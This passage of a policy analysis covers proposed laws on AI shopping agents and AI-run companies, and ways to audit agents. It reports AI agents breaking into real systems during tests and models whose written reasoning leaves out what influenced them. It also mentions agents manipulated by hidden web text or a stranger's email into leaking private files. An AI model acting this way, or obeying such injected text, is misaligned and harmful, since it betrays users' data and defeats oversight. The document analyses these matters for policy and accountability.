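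The draft treats a violation as a breach of an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices. The maximum civil penalty for knowingly breaking such a rule was $53,088 per violation in 2025. If the sale counted as one violation, the company would pay less than a tenth of what it earned. But the draft counts each affected user as a separate violation, which raises the theoretical maximum to about $10.6 billion. This wording settles how to count violations, a question that California's suit against OpenAI leaves open.

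No court would order that amount, because judges must consider the company's culpability, its past conduct, its ability to pay and whether the penalty would put it out of business. The draft also refers to the FTC "assessing" fines, but under existing law a court sets civil penalties of this kind. The provision might therefore mainly give the FTC more leverage in settlement talks.

A realistic penalty could still deter the sale if discovery were likely enough. If the company had a 10% chance of having to pay, the penalty would have to exceed $6 million, or $30 per user, to outweigh the $600,000 gain. Deregistration is a further deterrent because the company could lose its connection to the stores and therefore its business, although the draft does not bar the owners from starting a new company.

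Someone would first have to discover the sale. Users can see records of what the agent did on their behalf, but these would not normally include a transaction between its provider and a broker. Although the FTC would have to assess compliance regularly and accept complaints from users and platforms, evidence would most likely come from an employee or the broker's own records.

### Mistaken and manipulated agents

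The bill does less to help users when an agent loses their money by mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that in a case like the disputed hotel booking, S. 5051 would not determine whether the agent had bound the user, or how the user, hotel, platform and provider should share the loss. Existing rules on unauthorised card payments cover part of this, but legislators wrote them to deal with stolen cards and clerks' mistakes.

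If hidden text on a web page led the agent to choose the suite, the agent would have breached its duty of loyalty by departing from the user's reasonable expectations. But its provider only has to take "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply, and the draft attributes agents' violations to the provider when they form a pattern. A single deception that defeated reasonable safeguards might therefore leave nobody liable for the breach. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that such tricks may be hard to distinguish from legitimate persuasion, since sellers will try to make their pages attractive to agents.

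Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no right to sue. It creates a group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm to businesses and the government from fraud, misuse and "genuine mistake" by agents, but the group's task omits harm to consumers. Congress could improve the draft by requiring providers to refund unauthorised purchases up to a fixed amount and then recover the money from whoever caused the loss. Unlike shoppers, providers know their own error rates and can insure against them.

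### Agents that drive the user's browser

An agent can also shop through the ordinary website, using the customer's browser. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address this route and is written for agents that enter through a separate "door". Since the Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity in August, the browser route has carried less risk under the federal hacking law, so a provider may not need the official interface.

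The draft, read literally, puts the fewest duties on the least transparent agents. Providers must register before using the interface, and the draft defines a custodial user agent as one that deals with a platform in a "transparent" and "documented" way. A company whose agent poses as a human shopper could argue that its product falls outside that definition, so none of the six duties apply. The store may refuse unregistered agents, but it can do so only if it recognises them.

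The official interface has practical advantages that may attract providers anyway. Software that sends structured requests makes fewer mistakes than software that reads screenshots, and with guaranteed access, a provider's agent will not stop working because a page was redesigned. But a company that makes its money from selling data may value avoiding the duties more than either advantage.

A simple amendment would close most of this gap by applying the duties to any company that offers consumers an agent with access to their accounts, however the agent gets that access. The FTC could then pursue the seller of purchase histories whether its agent used the official interface or a browser. Registration could remain the condition for using the interface.

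The bill would not have covered OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face for another reason. They were in a test and had no consumer to whom they could owe loyalty. Warner cited their break-in when he presented his AI proposals, but his separate Secure AI Development Act, which would require testing of advanced models before release, addresses that problem more directly.

### Verification and the Federal Trade Commission

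For the interface to work, a store has to confirm within moments that an agent is registered, that a particular customer authorised it, and that the customer has not since withdrawn permission. Ellen Goodman, a law professor, wrote in Tech Policy Press about the draft that such prerequisites "are not yet in place". The bill would have NIST identify open protocols for proving delegation, checking an agent's identity and registration, revoking permission and keeping auditable records, or write model standards where no such protocols exist.

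The June draft gives NIST 180 days to settle the standards that platforms' interfaces should rely on. That looks optimistic, since NIST's current project on agent identity is progressing slowly and leaves outside agents for later. The deadlines are also in an odd order, because platforms would have to publish the technical documentation for their interfaces within 120 days, two months before the standards were due. Congress could fix this by starting the platforms' deadline when the standards are ready, though everyone would then start later.

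The Act would require the FTC to register providers, recognise certifiers, evaluate registrations, hear appeals from rejected agents, review platforms' fees and investigate complaints. Its staff of fewer than 1,500 also handles mergers, scams and false advertising. If 1,000 providers registered at once and each evaluation took one employee a week, about 40 people would have to work on nothing else for the FTC to finish within 180 days. Warner's office says the regime should be "swift enough to approve innovative user services or quickly curtail products" that betray users. Self-attestation and private certifiers make that speed more plausible, but only by moving much of the checking outside the agency.

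The FTC's independence matters because deregistration could cut a company off from every large platform. President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, without accusing them of misconduct. Commissioners who expect to be dismissed too might hesitate to deregister a company with friends in the White House, or might be quick to act against one in disfavour, as the Defense Department was with Anthropic. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary and the draft both leave the deregistration procedure to FTC rules. It would be safer for the statute to require published reasons, a hearing and prompt court review, while allowing immediate suspension of an agent that is stealing from users.

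### Whether existing consumer law is enough

In *Warner Drops the AI AGENT Act*, Nair (2026) describes the proposal as a challenge to the FTC's position that existing law is sufficient. That position has some support in past cases. The Federal Trade Commission Act already prohibits unfair or deceptive practices by almost any business, whether or not it uses AI. In 2023 the FTC used it against BetterHelp, an online therapy company that had promised to keep customers' health information private and then shared it with Facebook and others for advertising. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million. The same law would already apply to an agent provider that broke a similar promise, without a register or new standards.

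But BetterHelp had made a promise, whereas the seller of purchase histories disclosed the sale in its terms, so the FTC would find it harder to show deception. It could argue that the sale was unfair, but it would have to prove a substantial injury that customers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The company would reply that customers could have read the terms and chosen another agent. Even if the FTC won, it usually cannot obtain a civil penalty for a first offence unless the company also broke a specific rule or an earlier order. And the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the provision the FTC had long used to recover money in federal court allows only injunctions.

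Existing law also gives independent agents no general right to access large platforms, which matters to Warner as much as privacy does. In a speech published as *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), he said that Americans, "not big tech companies", should decide which services they use and where their data goes. He also argued against waiting for harm to appear before acting, saying that Congress had "largely stood on the sidelines" while social media changed the country.

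That comparison supports acting early on the data duties, because nobody can retrieve a purchase history once brokers have resold it. The case for acting early on the access rules is weaker. Congress can amend rules that turn out badly, but a rushed interface could give attackers a new way into millions of accounts. The FTC could enforce a ban on selling users' data as soon as Congress passed it, while the interface waits for NIST.

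## Licensing companies that are run by AI agents

Warner's bill assumes that people run the company behind each agent and can answer the FTC's letters. At Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna manages the stock, prices and hiring. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes the shop as an experiment that began in April. The people who launched it can presumably close it. But some lawyers think that, under existing law, an agent could run a company with nobody behind it.

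### How software could control a company

In 2014, the law professor Shawn Bayern described a way to put a program in control of a limited liability company (LLC), a common American form of business. An LLC's owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. Under Bayern's method, a founder forms an LLC and signs an operating agreement that binds the company to do whatever a particular program decides. The founder then transfers the program and some money to the company and resigns. The LLC now has no members, but it can still own property, sign contracts and sue.

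The last step is the weakest, because many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern argued that an operating agreement could override this rule in some states, or that two LLCs could become each other's members. The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that courts would be unlikely to accept such a reading. A founder can avoid the dispute by staying a member and never interfering. Arbel and colleagues point out that many states do not require an LLC to disclose its owners, so someone with a claim against the company might learn only its name and the address where it receives legal papers.

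In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki argued that governments would find it almost impossible to stop software from controlling companies. An American company can incorporate in one state and do business in all the others, which generally leave its internal organisation to the law of its home state. The home state collects the fees, while most of the harm a badly run company does falls on people elsewhere. If one state banned companies controlled by software, it would lose the fees and the companies would move. LoPucki expected such companies to prosper first in crime, where having no human controller for a court to punish is an advantage.

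Delaware's recent conduct fits LoPucki's account. Its taxes and fees on companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. In April the investor Mark Cuban wrote that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency, and Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" In June Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, the secretary of state, told the state's AI commission that a new type of company would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Delaware may soon have competitors. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports that President Javier Milei of Argentina also proposed a category of non-human corporation in June.

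### Delaware's draft, from application to dissolution

Governor Meyer launched a testing programme for AI in July 2025 (Delaware News, 2025), and a state committee produced a draft bill in June 2026. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which would be managed by an AI agent and owned by a single "member". An AIC could do any lawful business except banking.

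The draft has cleared a legislative subcommittee, but nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly by 19 November, according to Quinn. Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it needs votes from three-fifths of the members of each chamber. On 26 October James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee in Washington, asked Meyer for documents about safety assessments and industry involvement. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Comer raised the possibility of federal legislation to restrict state AI initiatives.

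Suppose a Delaware software firm wants an AI agent to run a travel agency for businesses. The firm applies to a new committee. In its application, it describes the service, the risks to customers and other people, and the plan for winding the business down if the test ends early. It also lists any Delaware rules it wants to be exempt from and proves that both the firm and the new AIC have enough capital.

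The firm must also describe its emergency measures and swear that it can terminate the agent, but it doesn't have to demonstrate that the measures work. Software can copy itself to other servers, so a firm that has never tried to switch off its agent may honestly but wrongly believe that it can. Demonstrating the measures to an inspector would cost little.

The committee has 30 days to decide, and can extend this once by another 30. It has ten voting members, including the attorney general and the chief justice of the state's Supreme Court. The governor appoints four members and also appoints the secretary of state, who chairs the committee and appoints two more. One administration's appointees would therefore hold at least seven of the ten votes.

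The committee considers whether the firm understands its product and has a sufficient plan to monitor the test, end it and protect customers if it fails. The committee does not have to test the agent. After approval, the firm may change the agent's abilities and training without asking anyone, as long as a summary in the AIC's operating agreement remains accurate. The travel agent that customers use a year later could therefore be quite different from the one the committee approved. In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, by contrast, such a change would void the agent's certification.

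Once the firm has formed the AIC, it receives a registration number. Before dealing with a customer, the AIC must disclose that number, the firm's name and contact details, the protection from liability, the date the test ends, and where to complain. It must also state that Delaware does not endorse the service. The firm reports any harmful incidents and opens its records to the secretary of state for audit on request, although the draft sets no standard for the audit.

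The test may last up to 24 months, but the programme ends after 30, so only firms registered in the first six months could use the full period. Read literally, the draft also lets an AIC test its service only with a "counterparty", a term defined to exclude individuals, so the travel agency could serve companies but not tourists. It would still handle the personal data of its clients' employees, who would receive none of the disclosures.

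The secretary of state may suspend the firm immediately, or order the AIC dissolved, if there are reasonable grounds to believe that it has broken the law, gone beyond its approved purpose or harmed the state's interests. The firm can appeal only to the committee. Nobody can appeal the committee's decision to admit or reject an applicant, and the draft exempts the programme's rules from the judicial review that normally applies to state agencies. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, would still hear customers' disputes with an AIC. It could also dissolve an AIC at the request of a creditor, the attorney general or the secretary of state.

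An official should be able to stop a dangerous agent before any hearing, but that does not justify barring court review afterwards. Without that review, a small firm could not challenge a rejection it blamed on favouritism, and people put at risk by a test could not challenge its approval.

### What an injured customer would recover

An AIC must always be "adequately capitalized". It has to be able to pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its business. It must also meet two numerical conditions:

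$$A > L + M \quad \text{and} \quad C \geq M$$

Here $A$ is the AIC's total assets and $L$ is its total liabilities, including possible ones such as those from a pending lawsuit. $C$ is its cash plus securities it can quickly turn into cash. $M$ is a minimum set by the secretary of state, and the draft gives neither a figure nor a method for choosing one.

Suppose $M$ is $100,000 and the travel agency passes comfortably. Then a stranger emails the AI agent and tricks it into sending out a client's staff files, including medical notes, and the client claims $500,000.

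| | Before the claim | After the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cash ($C$) | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Total assets ($A$) | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Liabilities ($L$) | $200,000 | $700,000 |
| Liabilities plus minimum ($L + M$) | $300,000 | $800,000 |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

The result depends on how the AIC values a pending lawsuit. If it assumed a 10% chance of losing and counted only $50,000, it would still pass. The draft has no rule for valuing such claims, and the agent whose mistake caused the claim may also keep the accounts.

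If the court awards the full $500,000, the client's recovery depends mainly on whether the software firm can pay. The draft obliges the firm, as the AIC's member, to add capital whenever the AIC falls short, and lets creditors enforce that duty. The AIC would need just over $400,000 more to pass the test again, which would be enough to pay everybody. But if the firm has no money, the AIC has only $400,000 to cover debts of $700,000. If all creditors share equally, each receives about 57 cents on the dollar, and the client gets roughly $286,000.

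An owner could easily arrange to have no money. The member can itself be an LLC, and the draft requires it to prove that it has enough capital when it applies, but not to keep any for itself afterwards. Laws against moving assets out of creditors' reach would catch only the most blatant cases.

The duty to add capital also conflicts with another provision of the draft, which protects owners by freeing the member from the AIC's debts, "by way of contribution or otherwise". If creditors can demand new capital whenever a large claim arrives, a solvent member has little protection. A firm in that position might dissolve the AIC and argue that it no longer has a company to fund. A judge would have to decide which provision prevails.

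The law professor Andrew Baker thinks the protection is too generous, according to TechSpot. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, notes that another law professor, Ann Lipton, questions whether it would work as intended. Both may be right, because the protection looks weak for an owner with money and strong for one without. Compulsory insurance, or a surety bond like Werbach's, would give injured customers something to collect in either case. The draft permits insurance but does not require it.

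### What the owner and the agent are presumed to know

The member loses its protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law", or let it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. The draft's definition of "willful" includes cases where the person only should have known that the law prohibited the conduct. The agent must record each action it takes, and the member may read the records, so a member could not easily claim not to have known about a practice that went on for months. If the AIC was short of capital when it caused the harm, claimants may also argue that it was merely the member's instrument or agent, an argument the draft otherwise rules out.

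Many laws require proof of what a defendant knew or intended, and a company without staff has no employees to question. Markovic summarises a study of AI-run companies by Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who warn that the evidence could lie in millions or billions of documents recording the software's reasoning. The draft avoids this search with two presumptions. A court would presume that an agent intended its actions and any consequence that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. It would also presume that the agent and the AIC know every fact that the agent holds or "can derive" from its structure, abilities and training.

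These presumptions would help claimants considerably. In the Hugging Face case, for example, the non-profit suing OpenAI has to show that the company acted "knowingly". If the defendant were an AIC, the court would start by presuming that it did.

The presumption about knowledge could also strengthen privacy law. Some models in the AgentDoxx experiments named interviewees from their training alone. If an AIC held such interviews with the names removed, a court could presume that it knew who had given them, and the AIC would struggle to call the data anonymous. But a capable model can derive a huge number of facts nobody has asked for. A court might presume the travel agency knew that a hotel's wiring was dangerous just because its agent could have worked this out from old photographs. A better rule would cover only facts that an agent could be expected to work out while doing its job. The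 presumption also applies only to the agent and the AIC, so it helps claimants less when the owner holds the money.

### The case for a supervised test

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a ban on companies run by AI would fail and push them offshore, "onto anonymous infrastructure beyond the reach of any court". With an AIC, an injured customer knows whom to sue, some capital is available to pay claims, and officials can shut the business down. Legislators would also have the results of a 30-month programme before deciding on permanent rules. Both writers have an interest in the scheme. Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing it, and Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee and set the minimum capital.

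Their argument would be stronger if operators needed an AIC. An ordinary LLC already protects its owners from most of its debts, and it does not require a committee, a capital test or an end date. If software can run an LLC in practice, an operator who wants to avoid scrutiny will choose one. Government Technology reports Patibanda-Sanchez's view that an agent probably could not start an LLC in Delaware, because the procedure has several "human touches", but a person willing to sign the papers removes that obstacle.

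An AIC offers more legal certainty than an LLC and can be exempted from some Delaware rules. Neither Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the draft, nor a fellow member could tell Spotlight Delaware which rules applicants would want waived. The agency responsible for a rule must agree to waive it, and criminal and consumer protection laws still apply. Delaware's privacy act probably counts as a consumer protection law, but it would be safer for the draft to name it.

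### Objections to protecting owners and choosing applicants

Should a legislature protect the owners of such companies at all? *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), a paper on legal personality for AI, warns that people could hide behind "synthetic fronts", and that limited liability already encourages owners to take risks at other people's expense. It adds that software can take part in commerce without becoming a legal person. The AIC partly answers these objections, because customers would at least learn the owner's name.

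Hoel and Aguirre are more concerned about deterrence. A company run by people avoids some crimes because its managers could go to prison, but an AI-run company risks only a fine or dissolution. They imagine thousands of such companies registered in the Marshall Islands and trading in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one, the group moves its assets to sister companies and forms new ones. Hoel and Aguirre would require every company to name at least one person who really controls it and answers for its actions. Delaware's draft provides for an individual who can act for the member, but does not make that person responsible for the agent's conduct. Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to serve as the accountable person.

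Advance approval also tends to favour large firms, because a firm with two employees may be unable to leave $100,000 in a bank account or pay lawyers to prepare its application. Evidence from licensed occupations gives some reason for caution. *Occupational Licensing* (2015), a White House report, found higher prices in 9 of 11 studies of stricter licensing, but better quality in only 2 of 12. Delaware's draft keeps some costs down with a short deadline, an application fee limited to the programme's expenses and an annual tax of $1,000. Its exemptions are a bigger threat to competition, because an approved firm could escape a rule that its rivals must still obey.

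A small test might also mislead legislators. Suppose 50 AICs operate for two years and none causes a disaster. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is still compatible with a disaster rate of up to about 6%. If 10,000 companies later operated under the same rules, nearly 600 could cause disasters. The rate might be higher outside the programme, because the committee chose the 50 firms and their customers had been warned. A test of this size would also reveal little about large groups of companies that pass assets to one another.

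Despite these objections, advance review has an advantage over lawsuits in some cases. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that regulation works better when those who cause harm cannot pay for it or are likely to escape being sued. Liability works better when those who cause harm know more about the risks than a regulator does, and it avoids the cost of reviewing everyone in advance. A company with little money and no human manager may well be unable to pay and hard to sue. A large AI developer can pay and is easier to sue, and it knows far more about its models than an official could learn in 30 days. On this reasoning, Delaware is right to review AI-run companies in advance, but it should examine more closely their funding and whether they can stop their agents.

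### Narrower licences and outright bans

Legislators could instead license agents only for particular acts, such as spending money or signing contracts, whatever kind of company runs them. Such a licence would be harder to avoid by choosing another form of company. Hacker and Holweg's "traffic light" system for contracts resembles this approach. Nearly every American state now takes the opposite approach, having adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which lets "electronic agents" form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it.

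A licence for every agent that can spend money would cover millions of shopping assistants. It would add little protection for small card payments, which banks already supervise and can often reverse. Licensing makes more sense for agents that hold other people's money or make irreversible payments. Almost every state already licenses businesses that transmit money, so legislators could extend those laws to cover agents. Such licensing would not restrain an agent that reads public forums and reports the writers' names to its user, because it doesn't need to buy or sign anything.

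Other states have tried to rule out legal status for AI. Idaho banned legal personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah followed in 2024. Markovic counts at least four such states but notes that these bans offer little protection, because a company run by software would still be an ordinary company. The company is the legal person, so the agent doesn't need that status. An Ohio bill from 2025 would go further and bar AI systems from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. It would bind companies formed in Ohio, but if LoPucki's argument is right, their founders would incorporate in another state.

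Laws on professional licences are harder to avoid, because they regulate the work no matter where the company is incorporated. In 2025 Oregon barred AI agents from using nurses' titles, and Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. A Delaware AIC that treated patients in Illinois would have to obey the Illinois law. Within Delaware, however, an applicant could ask the committee to waive a licence requirement, and the agent could do the work without the licence if the board that issues it agreed.

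## Records, testing and independent audits

Whoever licenses or registers an agent needs a way to check that its operator keeps to the conditions. Delaware's draft would let the secretary of state audit an AI-run company's records but does not define the audit's scope. Warner's bill would leave much of the checking to private certifiers. Governments have required audits of trading software, social networks and hiring tools for years, with mixed results.

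### What an auditor can learn from each kind of evidence

Suppose someone complains that the trip-booking agent forwards private emails, and a regulator sends an auditor to the agent's provider. The auditor could ask for four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | What the agent opened and sent, when, and to whom | Why it did so, and whether the log is complete |
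| Permissions | Which accounts it could reach and how much it could spend | Whether it used that access, and whether whoever granted it had the right to |
| Test results | How often one version failed in the situations tested | How it behaves in other situations or after an update |
| The provider's procedures | Whether staff have rules for approving changes and responding to alarms | Whether they follow the rules |

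Logs are often too long to read. If the agent takes a million actions a year and wrongly forwards ten messages, the share of bad entries $p$ is 1 in 100,000. An auditor who draws $n$ entries at random finds at least one of them with probability

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

For a sample of 1,000 entries, $P$ is about 1%. For $P$ to reach 95%, the auditor would need to read more than 250,000 entries.

In practice, auditors would use software to search the whole log, but software misses things too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic found three and announced them in July. It found a fourth in August only because METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had asked for transcripts, and the staff assembling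 them noticed a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no others as serious.

Finding out why an agent did something is harder. The log may include the reasoning a language model writes before it acts, but that reasoning can leave out what influenced the model. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average.

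An auditor can get better evidence by experiment. Suppose the agent forwarded the traveller's mail after reading a stranger's message. The auditor could recreate the task and run it 100 times with that message and 100 times without it. If the agent forwards the mail in 40 of the first 100 runs and in none of the others, the message is very probably the cause. This works only if the provider has kept the same version of the model, the agent's instructions and everything the agent had read, so a log of actions alone is not enough.

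### Rules for automated trading

Financial firms have long used software that buys and sells without a person approving each order, which makes trading the closest working precedent. Under MiFID II, an EU directive that has applied since 2018, a firm that trades by algorithm must notify its own national regulator and the regulator of each exchange it uses. The firm usually needs a licence, but its individual algorithms do not.

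The firm must test an algorithm away from the live market before using it, and then monitor it in real time with alerts that arrive within five seconds of a problem. It must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once, an ability known as "kill functionality". High-frequency traders must keep time-stamped records of every order, including cancelled ones, for five years. When a firm reports a completed trade, it must identify the algorithm that made the decision, and regulators can demand a description of the firm's strategies, limits and tests. The AI Act's duty to keep logs is weaker, because it covers only high-risk systems and the minimum period is six months.

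The American market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, puts the main duty on brokers. A broker that connects a trader to an exchange must have automatic checks that block orders above set limits and orders that look like mistakes. The broker must generally control these checks so that the trader cannot loosen them, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

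The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, a large American share trader. In the summer of 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth, which still contained a disused function. On 1 August, the new orders triggered that function. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes and traded 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million. The SEC fined it $12 million the next year and made it hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

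Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The company had no procedure for responding to such messages, and no automatic check that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. Investigators could at least reconstruct the cause with confidence because they could read the old function's code, whereas a language model's parameters cannot be read in that way.

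In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, proposed to register traders who connected directly to exchanges by computer. These traders would have had to keep their source code where the CFTC and the Justice Department could inspect it without a subpoena. They objected that the code was their most valuable secret and that a leak from the government could ruin them. In 2016 the CFTC offered to require a subpoena or a vote of its commissioners before any inspection. It withdrew the plan in 2020 and adopted general principles that leave exchanges to write the detailed rules.

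AI developers would probably resist disclosing their models' parameters as strongly as traders resist disclosing their code, and inspectors would learn less from the parameters than from the code. Auditors of agents therefore need the right to run the system more than they need access to its parameters.

Much of the trading regime would transfer well to agents that spend money. A bank or card network could act as the broker does, enforcing limits that neither the agent nor its provider can change. The regime transfers less well to privacy. Every order passes through an exchange and consists of a few numbers that a computer can check, whereas an agent can read a mailbox without any comparable check. Halting an agent also doesn't undo the disclosure of information it has already emailed to someone.

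### Facebook's privacy assessments

The FTC required outside checks on privacy before it required them on AI. In 2011 it accused Facebook of deceiving users about who could see their information. The settlement, final in 2012, required an independent professional to assess the company's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC as its assessor.

PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 2017 and concluded that they were working effectively. During those two years, a newspaper reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica held data taken from Facebook users through a personality quiz. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

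The terms of the assessments help explain PwC's conclusion. The lawyer Megan Gray pointed out in 2018 that the FTC's orders called for "assessments", which are looser than audits. The assessor could measure a company against controls that the company had chosen and rely heavily on what its managers said. An assessor could therefore report truthfully that Facebook had the controls it described, even if those controls did little to stop app developers from misusing data.

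The FTC changed the terms in 2019, when Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty. The new order lets the FTC approve and remove the assessor, who must gather facts and test controls independently and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. In 2023 the FTC said the new assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the programme, and proposed stricter limits on the company, which contested them. Facebook still paid the assessor, so the better result probably came mainly from the FTC's control over the appointment and the assessor's duty to test.

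### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of commercial hiring software since July 2023. An employer that uses such software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor examine it every year, must publish the results and must tell applicants about the software. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each racial group and sex by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If the software passes 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination, but the city law sets no minimum.

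For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

The law effectively lets employers decide whether it applies to them, so these figures do not show how many employers broke it. The law covers software whose score replaces human judgement or counts for more than any other factor. Two companies could use the same product, and only the one that gave the score more weight would need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said they were not covered. The study calls this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is exempt.

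Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that employers published were below 0.8, but people in the audit business doubted that the published audits were typical. In interviews for *Auditing Work*, by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, some said that many products on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Keeping a bad result private can make financial sense. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a published ratio of 0.7 could help applicants win a much more expensive lawsuit.

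Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law "has not effectively established an auditing regime". Employers usually rent the software, and neither they nor their auditors can normally examine the vendor's training data or code. A hotel chain would face the same difficulty if it had to commission an audit of an agent it rented from an AI company.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The city agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints, although rejected applicants seldom know that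 software was involved. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls about hiring software.

### Who pays, who sets the scope and who controls access

An auditor who depends on the audited company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured this effect in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal standard, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment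 changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

Independence rules usually let companies pay their own auditors. Since 2002, American law has barred accountants from selling most kinds of consulting to companies whose accounts they audit, and a public board inspects the accountants' work, but the companies still pay them. Warner's bill would disqualify a certifier that is owned or controlled by one provider, or that gets most of its revenue from one. A certifier that earned a third of its revenue from each of three providers would qualify, though losing any of them would hurt it badly.

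Paying auditors from a common fund and assigning them at random would suit routine audits of agents, because it removes the auditor's reason to please the client. But it requires competent auditors, and few people outside the large developers currently know how to test these systems. The Gujarat auditors also had an agreed way to measure smoke. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of whether people could lose control of AI has no comparably settled methods of measurement, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify. She wants outside investigators to form and test their own hypotheses instead of checking a company's list.

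Her argument is convincing for the most capable models, but privacy and spending raise simpler questions. A regulator could specify tests for whether an agent exceeds its budget, obeys instructions hidden in a stranger's email, or names the author of an anonymous interview. If the regulator writes the tests, the provider cannot limit the audit to easy ones. Providers would train their agents to pass a fixed set of tests, so the regulator would need to change the examples regularly and keep them secret until after the audit.

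The scope must also include the agent's instructions, payment limits and access to accounts. A large change to any of these should require new tests, as a change to the model would.

### What METR learned from withheld material

A company that controls access can weaken an audit without choosing or paying the auditor. METR assessed Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 under an unpaid agreement. METR (2026) states that it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, that it had ten business days to test the model, and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

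In October, three METR researchers reviewed the internal version of part of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither.

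METR got more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's public report had said that AI was speeding up the research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the internal version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the company had plausibly exceeded that figure. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the internal indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

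The public could not check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it removed confidential details that might help competitors move faster. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings relied on the redacted material.

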